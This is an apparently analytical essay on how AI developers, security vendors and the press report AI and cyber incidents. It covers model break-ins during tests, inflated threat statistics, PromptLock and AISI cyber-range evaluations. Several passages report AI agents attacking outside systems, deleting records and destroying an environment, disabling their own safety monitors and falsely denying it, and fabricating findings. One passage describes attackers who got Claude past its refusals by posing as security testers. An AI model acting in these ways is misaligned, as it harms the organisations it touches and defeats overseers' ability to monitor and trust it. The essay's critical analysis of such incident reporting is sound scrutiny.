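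Anthropic also had to explain why nobody had noticed. It said in its July post that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. "It seems like they weren't even looking," said Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted in CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. Anthropic then clarified that real-time monitoring had existed but that, because of the misunderstanding with its partner, nobody had set it up to watch for this threat. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only run automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. The three statements are compatible, but only the last gives readers much idea of how likely the company was to catch a break-in.

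The August post also said that the incidents were not "operational issues alone", and on 9 September Anthropic withdrew its July verdict. The new assessment identified biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Their reasoning was biased because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were reckless because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

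Two experiments on Mythos 5 support the change. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

In the second experiment, the researchers restarted the model from the moment before it committed to uploading the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside systems in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause of the attack, the model should have attacked less often once it began to doubt that belief. The July explanation was still partly right,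 because when a line in the data stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

In July, Anthropic stressed that its most recent model stopped once it realised its target was real. When researchers reran that model from points in the same episode for the September assessment, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. The assessment also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post had not mentioned, and added a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search had missed.

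Anthropic, which published six days after finding the incidents, attributed its early overconfidence partly to its wish to disclose quickly. OpenAI, by contrast, explained its late notice to Australia by saying it had wanted to finish investigating first. Early notice is more useful to victims, who can change their passwords without knowing why a model attacked them, but the first explanation is provisional.

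Anthropic's September account was more damaging to the company than its July one. Anthropic admitted that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because staff found that version more usable. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake. An admission that hurts the company deserves more trust than an excuse, but Anthropic had other reasons to make it. METR, an independent evaluator, was about to examine the records and might have reached the same conclusion. In the same assessment, Anthropic reported that newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of simulated runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, and used the incidents to support its call for slower AI development. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check at least part of its account.

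On one point, Anthropic's milder wording was more accurate than the press coverage. Anthropic described an open path to the internet, but Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company said its models "broke out" of an isolated environment. The September assessment complicates this slightly, because Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise. Even so, no model had to defeat a working barrier.

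Several heads of security companies also blamed the tests. "The environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model," one told Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, about a month before Anthropic revised its account. Anthropic still says that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. The misconfigured test explains how the models reached other companies' systems, and the faults in the models help explain why they attacked what they found.

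### OpenAI's "benign" explanation

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work, and that one of them had then denied it. OpenAI suggested the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

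Over-persistence is a convenient fault for a developer to admit, because customers want an agent that keeps working when a task is hard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, had already said that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Anthropic called a similar tendency in its own models "recklessness", which sounds much worse, although the two companies were describing different events.

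TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* added in its headline that the agents "lied about it", while ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) used "denied". Lying requires knowing that a statement is false, and a false denial does not by itself establish that knowledge. OpenAI's account was closer to the evidence than TechSpot's headline because it left the agents' motives open. Simply calling the behaviour benign would also have claimed more than the company knew. OpenAI published the cases within 17 days of the first one, far sooner than it published the incidents from May and June, so it also had little time to find an explanation.

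### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about the cause of a December 2025 outage, though they disputed few of the facts. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (February 2026) reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at its cloud business, AWS. Its account of the main outage relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a rebuttal.

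| Point | Financial Times | Amazon's rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | One system that customers use | One cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Action by the AI tool | Kiro, a coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Not addressed |
| Cause | Errors involving AI tools | "User error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI" |
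| Second outage | Yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

Amazon and the Financial Times gave compatible explanations of the December outage. Amazon's explanation concerns the permissions Kiro had, while the Financial Times stressed what Kiro did with them. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but in this case it had the permissions of the engineer using it, and a human error had made those broader than expected.

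Amazon argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. An engineer with too much access can indeed delete the wrong thing too. But an agent such as Kiro can choose its own steps, while an ordinary script follows steps that a person wrote in advance. Telling whether the problem was the permissions or the agent's choices would require knowing whether a competent engineer with the same access and task would have deleted the environment. Amazon's internal report might settle this, but the company never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

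The "user" here was an Amazon employee, so the company was still accepting some blame, but it was also protecting Kiro, which it sells to other businesses. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson saying that Kiro "puts developers in control" and asks for authorisation by default. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the Air France pilots had minutes to rescue a failing flight. Someone at Amazon could have limited Kiro's access in advance with an ordinary setting, and "user error" is a fair description when the user had that kind of control.

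Even so, Amazon's description was incomplete. The company responded to the outage by requiring a second person to review changes to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that this review had not been mandatory before. The new rule suggests that Amazon's procedures were at fault as well as whoever set the permissions.

Amazon had a stronger case about the extent of the damage. Readers of the Financial Times headline could easily think that much of the internet had gone down, but the article described an interruption to one system. The newspaper's sources may also have had their own motives. Some employees told it that they doubted the value of AI tools for most of their work, at a time when Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Amazon's denial of the second outage is harder to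 assess. Three employees said that Amazon Q Developer was involved in it, and the company's wording does not rule out an event that disrupted Amazon internally without affecting AWS.

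## Security vendors and exaggerated threats, from computer viruses to AI ransomware

Amazon had reason to play down what its AI tool had done. Security vendors usually have the opposite incentive, because worried customers buy more protection. Vendors were publishing forecasts and loss estimates long before criminals had AI, so outsiders have had time to check some of the older claims.

### The Michelangelo virus

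The Michelangelo virus spread on floppy disks. If somebody started an infected PC on 6 March of any year, the virus overwrote parts of the hard disk and the owner lost the data on it. It was named after the artist, who was born on that date.

In January 1992, news agencies reported that the manufacturer Leading Edge had shipped up to 500 computers infected with the Michelangelo virus. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) gives a dated list of agency stories from the following weeks. At the end of January, John McAfee, whose company was the largest seller of antivirus software, said there had been about 6,000 reports of the virus in the previous year. Each report came from a site that might have one infected machine or a hundred. On 11 February, Reuters published McAfee's estimate of five million infected computers worldwide. By early March, television presenters were telling viewers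 that the virus lay dormant in "an estimated 5 million" computers, without saying whose estimate it was.

The January figure gave little support to the February one. Even at a hundred infected machines per site, 6,000 sites would have meant 600,000 computers, so most of the infections would have had to be at places that had reported nothing. In *The Little Virus That Didn't*, McAfee gave Smith a different basis for the estimate, citing a study that had found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. McAfee also claimed to have offered reporters a range, "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick".

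| Who | Figure | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Brunnstein, University of Hamburg | 25% of PCs in the United States infected | Forecast |
| John McAfee | 50,000 to 5 million computers worldwide | Forecast |
| Charles Rutstein, researcher at a computer security association | No more than 10,000 computers worldwide | Forecast |
| John McAfee, afterwards | About 10,000 computers hit | Estimate from victims' phone calls |
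| Associated Press and *USA Today* | A few thousand computers hit | Journalists' search for victims |
| AT&T | 2 of its roughly 250,000 PCs lost data | Company's own count |

McAfee reached the final figure by counting the calls from victims and guessing that they made up 5% of the total.

Several people argued afterwards that the publicity had prevented a disaster by persuading computer owners to remove Michelangelo. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) provides evidence on this claim from six years of IBM virus records covering several hundred thousand PCs. In the two weeks before 6 March 1992, virus reports reached record levels because so many people were checking their machines, but they found an older virus called Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo. IBM had estimated at the time that random hardware failures would destroy about as many hard disks on 6 March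 as Michelangelo would. The publicity probably did save some data, but there were never millions of infections to clean up.

McAfee denied exaggerating to sell software, and told Smith that the scare had cost the company money because many callers were using its products without paying. Graham Cluley, who was a programmer at a rival firm in 1992, writes in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* (2012) that McAfee's company raised $42 million by selling shares that October, and suggests that the publicity helped.

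Commercial interest did not reliably predict who exaggerated the threat. Brunnstein, an academic, made the most extreme forecast. Peter Tippett, who chaired an antivirus company, told the Associated Press that people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to get the virus. IBM's researchers were developing antivirus technology too. Journalists could have relied on the cautious experts from the start, as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* largely did.

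### How one survey answer becomes $10 billion

Anyone could check the Michelangelo forecasts on 7 March, but there is no set date for checking estimates of what cybercrime costs. Many come from surveys that ask people how much they have lost. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) showed why such surveys tend to produce figures that are far too high.

A survey of this kind estimates the national loss by multiplying the average reported loss by the population:

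national loss = population × (sum of reported losses ÷ number of respondents)

If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One person who reports losing $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total. An unverified claim of $7,500 adds $1.5 billion.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 respondents truthfully report losing $500 each. The estimate is then $1 billion. If an eleventh invents a loss of $50,000, the estimate rises to $11 billion. Underreporting cannot offset this error, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the estimate by only $100 million.

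A larger survey sample does not solve the problem if false claims are as common as real losses, because both grow with the sample. Victims may also be more willing than other people to respond. If half of the victims respond but only a tenth of everyone else does, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is.

Even if everyone answers a survey about losses honestly, a few people usually account for most of the money lost. In a 2007 survey of phishing, the research firm Gartner found a median loss of $200 but a mean of $857. A sample of ordinary size contains very few of the people with the largest losses, so the estimated total depends heavily on which of them it includes.

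Careful researchers can catch some of these errors. In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission threw out two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it contradicted the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it. Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft, found that the cybercrime surveys they examined ignored such safeguards. A vendor can publish an inflated total in good faith, but it has little commercial reason to look for mistakes.

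In a 2011 report paid for by the British government, Detica, a security consultancy owned by the arms manufacturer BAE, put the annual cost of cybercrime to the UK at £27 billion. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011) objected that 60% of the total came from espionage and the theft of business secrets, and that outsiders could not verify the calculations. Detica's technical director said in Information Age's *Cost of cyber crime is not science fiction, says Detica* that the £9.2 billion for stolen intellectual property included a guess at how much the thieves could earn from it. The director defended the report as a "first effort".

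The Ministry of Defence's chief scientist then asked a group of mostly academic researchers for more reliable figures. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, the resulting 2012 study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, treated each type of crime separately and separated what criminals take from what everyone else spends on security. It found that tax and welfare fraud, older crimes that had moved online, cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds a year. Payment card fraud and similar crimes cost a few pounds, and crimes that exist only because of the internet cost tens of pence.

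Defending against the new crimes may cost ten times as much as the crimes do. For example, the network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. Anderson and colleagues recommended spending less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. They also said inflated counts of phishing sites and attackers had led some police forces to think the problem was too big to tackle, when a few gangs were behind many of the incidents.

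Vendors' totals were far larger. *Measuring Cybercrime* (Clayton, 2012) lists McAfee's 2009 figure of $1 trillion worldwide, which Clayton attributed to "very dubious multiplication", and Symantec's 2012 figure of $110 billion, which came from consumer surveys. Clayton had worked on the Anderson study, so was not a neutral judge. The totals cover different things, and nobody had good data on the cost of espionage. Still, the two vendors' figures differ by a factor of nine, so buyers could learn little from either about how much protection was worth buying.

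### Attacks that vendors leave out

Vendors' commercial interests can also make a threat look smaller than it is. In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared security companies' public threat reports, which describe attacks or misuse the companies say they detected, with reports from independent research centres. They found that the companies concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent targets and neglected attacks on civil society, such as human rights groups and other campaigners.

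Their explanation is that a threat report also serves as an advertisement. A bank or a ministry may hire a firm that has exposed spies in a similar organisation's network, but a small campaign group cannot afford one. A firm sees most about the networks it is paid to watch, and it publishes only some of what it sees. Because few vendors have a reason to look for governments hacking their critics, scholars and officials who rely on vendors' reports may conclude that it seldom happens.

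Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a research centre that studies attacks on civil society, so the authors had an interest in showing that such work was needed. The omission also matters for AI. If vendors write most of the reports on AI-assisted attacks, we would expect to read more about attacks on large companies than about the harassment of journalists or the surveillance of exiles.

### The 80% figure for AI ransomware

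Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks to groups that used AI. Siegel and Zeijlemaker belonged to the cybersecurity programme at MIT's Sloan School of Management. The other two authors worked for Safe Security, which sold software for measuring cyber risk, and one of them had co-founded it. The title page listed these affiliations. One of the paper's recommendations was that companies use automated AI tools to measure their risk, and a footnote cited a Safe Security blog post about its own product.

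For their 2024 figures, the researchers counted every attack by a gang once they had classed that gang as a user of AI.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | In the 80.83%? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
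| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| All ten groups | 2,811 | 2,272 attacks |

The bottom row shows an error unrelated to the question of who used AI. Siegel and colleagues gave 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware attacks, but it is exactly the sum for these ten groups. The 80.83% is therefore eight gangs' share of the attacks by ten gangs, and it leaves out attacks by all others. Elsewhere they wrote that the ten groups accounted for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, there were about 3,500 attacks, and the eight gangs carried out roughly 65% of them. The paper also lists all ten groups, including Play and Medusa, as "AI-associated", which would make the AI-associated share of the 2,811 attacks 100%.

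The evidence that the eight gangs used AI was weak. The paper gives one reference for each gang, and only two of these references mention AI in their titles. The one for Akira predicts that the gang will launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. The other is a report by the security firm Check Point on Funksec, the smallest of the eight, which carried out 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks that spread automatically but did not use AI, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

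Siegel and colleagues overstated their result before any journalist saw it. Their statistics concerned attacks by "AI-enabled Threat Actors", but their summary claimed that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". A gang that once used a chatbot to polish an email would count as AI-enabled, even though AI was not driving its attacks.

Trade publications repeated the stronger version in September 2025. Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) assured readers, "This statistic isn't theoretical". Çelebi's *MIT Sloan* (2025) reported that 80% of attacks "now rely on AI" and credited only the university in its headline, though its text also named Safe Security. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that criminals had used AI in 80.8% of the attacks investigated. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* (2025) predicted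 a decline in the remaining fifth, which consisted entirely of attacks by Play and Medusa.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware gangs, called the paper "almost complete nonsense". As quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Beaumont objected that it described, without evidence, almost every major gang as using AI, and that it included Emotet, malware that had long since disappeared. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, wrote that the paper never explained how it determined that a gang was using AI. Hutchins had tracked many of the gangs himself and said they were not using it.

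Hutchins also complained that some of the gangs in the paper had died out before 2023. This is true of several of the paper's examples, such as Maze and Conti, but none of those contributed to the 80.83%. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont argued that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing", because the firms that investigate break-ins find that attackers get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched devices. This claim went further than the evidence, which is good on how attackers get in but much weaker on whether they used AI to write their code or sort through what they stole.

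MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also removed references to the paper from its own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. The paper had given a measurement of ransomware gangs' AI use to two decimal places, but Siegel told reporters that its main points were that the gangs were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare.

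### PromptLock

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it called PromptLock. Its researchers had found copies on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking.

Unlike ordinary ransomware, PromptLock used a language model to write some of its code while it ran. It contained written instructions for OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-20b, which generated short scripts from them. The program ran these scripts to list the files on a computer, examine them, copy some of them out and encrypt them.

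In its original announcement, ESET was careful to say that nobody had seen PromptLock in a real attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. A function for destroying data, ESET added, appeared to be incomplete. In the same announcement, ESET warned that AI could "supercharge" ransomware and directed readers to its threat report and a paper on AI in cyber-defence.

According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the doctoral student Md Raz and colleagues at New York University had built PromptLock to demonstrate that language models could carry out a complete attack by themselves. On 3 September ESET updated its announcement to acknowledge that the researchers' prototype closely resembled the files it had found, and said that this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. But it maintained that its findings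 "remain valid" and that the files were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

Whether ESET's claim to have found "the first AI-powered ransomware" is right depends on what counts as ransomware. The program was built to encrypt files and could do so, which is enough for a technical definition. Most readers, however, would take the claim to mean that criminals had begun using it. ESET said in the text of its announcement that there were no known attacks, but the headline claim was easier to repeat.

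Some later accounts dropped the qualification. On 6 September, three days after ESET's update, the South African broadcaster eNCA still announced "First ever AI powered ransomware uncovered". Others exaggerated ESET's mistake. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reported that ESET thought it had found the ransomware "in the wild" (in use by real attackers), which ESET had expressly not claimed.

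The OECD monitor's entry on PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), correctly classes it as a hazard because no harm had occurred, but the margin was narrow. The monitor's software labelled three of the entry's five articles as describing a hazard and two as describing an incident, and the most common label decides the category. One of the two was eNCA's report, which the software labelled an incident on the grounds that the ransomware "directly causes harm" by encrypting data, although PromptLock had no known victims. If one of the careful articles had instead resembled eNCA's, the monitor would have classed a university experiment as an AI incident.

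The MIT paper and ESET's PromptLock announcement both encouraged the belief that AI ransomware had arrived, but ESET's claim was much easier to check. ESET described how the program worked and published digital fingerprints of seven files, a type of indicator of compromise that lets others look for the same attack. In the MIT paper, Siegel and colleagues gave nothing comparable for the 2,272 attacks they attributed to gangs using AI.

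### What vendors know about real attacks

Security vendors can fairly reply that they hold data nobody else has. They run software on millions of machines, investigate break-ins and collect malicious files, so the public would know very little if it ignored everyone who sells protection. IBM could judge the Michelangelo virus correctly because it had counted infections for years. The people who discredited the 80% figure also came from the security industry and relied partly on their own records of the gangs.

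This defence works only when the vendor's claim rests on its private data. A firm that has investigated a thousand break-ins can report what the intruders did, but it may have no special knowledge of what they will do next year or what software they used to plan the attack. Client confidentiality is a good reason to withhold names but a weaker reason to withhold the method of counting, which IBM published.

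Criminals and spies do use AI. In July 2025, a month before the PromptLock announcement, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported an attack on government bodies with a program called LameHug, which used a language model to write commands for collecting files. That August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them, and it later reported an espionage campaign. In early 2026 SANS, a company that sells security training, described criminals using AI to sort stolen records, write extortion notes that list the most damaging items, and negotiate with victims through chatbots at any hour and in several languages.

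By July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, there was no serious doubt that AI systems could get into a real company's network. The 2025 criticism of the MIT paper can't be used to judge how dangerous these systems have become since then.

None of these cases shows what share of attacks involves AI. To find out, investigators would need to take a representative sample of attacks, define what counts as using AI, and look for evidence of it in each one. Much of that evidence never reaches the victim. A phishing email written by a model may look just like one written by a person, and a victim's server keeps no record of a chatbot that helped the attacker write code. When attackers use a commercial AI service, its developer may have logs of the conversation. But when they run a downloaded model on their own computers, as PromptLock was designed to do, perhaps no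 company has a record.

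## AI developers' reports of danger in their own models

An AI developer has logs that security vendors lack, and it learns what a new model can do before outsiders try it. But it makes money from its models, and a customer who reads that one of them could hack a bank may conclude that it is also very good at ordinary programming.

### The argument that danger sells

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing English. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it held back the full model and published a version about a twelfth of the size. Headlines described an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built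 and published a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Critics still cite GPT-2 as an early case of a warning that worked as publicity. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, and it described the staged release as an experiment in how to publish such research. But it did need investors, and it set up a for-profit arm the month after it announced GPT-2. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. It is not known whether the warning helped attract that money.

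In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts about its product. If a social media company tells advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, a critic who warns that the company controls people's minds has accepted the sales pitch. Vinsel was complaining about academics and journalists, but an AI developer that warns about its own model supplies both the boast and the criticism. Others then repeat the warning. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport objected to a *New York Times* column whose author interrupted writing about the war with Iran to warn about an Anthropic model.

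Some critics suspect a political motive as well. Strict rules on AI would burden large developers less than small ones, and they might outlaw the freely downloadable models that compete with paid ones. In November 2025, after an Anthropic report alarmed a US senator, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to shape regulation in their own favour. The Stack also quotes LeCun accusing Anthropic of wanting downloadable models "regulated out of existence". Meta had published such models itself, so it stood to lose from rules against them.

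The main reply is that warnings are a risky way to advertise. A developer that has publicly described a danger can hardly claim in court later that it did not know about it. Legislators can quote the warning in support of rules the developer dislikes, and cautious customers may buy something else. Governments can also take a model off the market. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* mentions a US directive that forced Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5 worldwide. A developer that only wanted to show off could do so without frightening anyone by publishing test scores in mathematics or programming.

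This reply is good but incomplete, because the publicity is immediate and the drawbacks may take years to appear. A company that needs money soon might accept the later drawbacks in exchange for the publicity.

When an AI company prepares to sell shares, investors want to hear that its models can do remarkable things, and governments want to hear that the models are under control. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) pointed out that awe at the technology was good for business and would make the company more attractive if it went public, as was rumoured. By the autumn, Anthropic was preparing to go public.

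American securities law limits how far a company can act on this incentive. Investors can sue over a misleading registration statement, the document in which a company describes itself before selling shares, whether the company hid a danger or invented an ability. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI.

A developer can address both audiences by announcing a danger together with the safeguard against it. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability, and also reported results from a test, which it designed and ran itself, of attempts to trick the model into fulfilling forbidden hacking requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for an earlier model.

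### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Anthropic published the report that alarmed the senator, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on 13 November 2025. It described how a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a "handful" of the intrusions succeeded. It believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and that the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

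The attackers chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small technical tasks. They persuaded Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. People approved the main steps, such as breaking in and choosing which data to take.

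Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based the figure on the pace and number of requests, but did not explain what counted as a unit of work. Two worked examples in the report allow a rough check. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the ranges were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share was between about 1% and 14%, so the estimate of Claude's share is, if anything, low. But these times exclude the work of building the attack software, and a brief human decision, such as whether to break into a government agency, may matter more than hours of scanning.

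Anthropic also admitted that Claude made serious mistakes. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or by presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. One reason to believe this admission is that it makes the model look less impressive.

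The company's shorter web summary originally said, mistakenly, that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure was perhaps a thousand times too high, although even the corrected rate is too fast for a person.

Like security vendors' threat reports, Anthropic's report promoted a product. In it, the company defended continuing to develop models that criminals can misuse in this way by saying that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

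Security specialists complained most about the lack of usable evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise and did not name the attackers' tools, so readers could not search their own networks for the same intruders. One consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators with its own report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models.

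Volexity had to infer the use of AI, partly from nonsensical decisions by the attackers, while Anthropic could observe it directly but probably saw less of what happened inside the victims' networks. Since the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools, fingerprints of those tools would not have identified them. Still, Anthropic presumably knew which internet addresses they had connected from. It notified affected organisations and the authorities and may have passed on such details privately, but this does not help outsiders check its account.

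Other objections were weaker. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models gave attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when everyone else had to put up with refusals and nonsense. But the figure described how much of the work Claude did, not how often it obeyed or succeeded. Ars Technica raised a better objection by asking what so much automation was worth if so few attacks succeeded. Still, failed attempts may not matter much to a spy agency if they take little of its staff's time.

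MITRE, an American non-profit, later added the operation to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. The entry describes the operation using more than 20 standard techniques, which gives defenders a common vocabulary for it. It does little to corroborate the story, because every technique has the same single reference and the wording closely follows Anthropic's report. MITRE's editors evidently found the account credible enough to include, though they described the link to China only as likely. In their summary, they described operations, including data theft, "at approximately 30 entities", but they left out how few of the attacks succeeded, so a reader could easily conclude that all 30 lost data.

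### Mythos Preview and the network tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general sale because of its skill at hacking. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their software, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic claimed that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws that attackers could exploit. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary for a general audience, turned this into the broader claim that the AI could break into "almost any computer on Earth".

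The sceptic Gary Marcus bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", though he admitted in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that he had not tried it. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, said the world had no choice but to take the threat seriously. Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous October of using fear to win favourable regulation, which makes his endorsement more persuasive than an ally's.

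The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, soon provided better evidence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model's attacks on The Last Ones, a "cyber range", or simulated computer network built for practising attacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16.

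AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. The test range had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
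|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Cooling Tower | Not solved |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | Solved in every completed run |

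Shah (2026) reports the May results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend.

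Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges. This counts against any suggestion that only Anthropic had built something so dangerous, but it also makes the original warning more credible. If Anthropic had made up the ability for publicity, a competitor's model would hardly have shown it in a government test soon afterwards.

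The December test addressed the biggest gap in the April one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to work out for themselves how to obtain the administrator's password data for the network's research section. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

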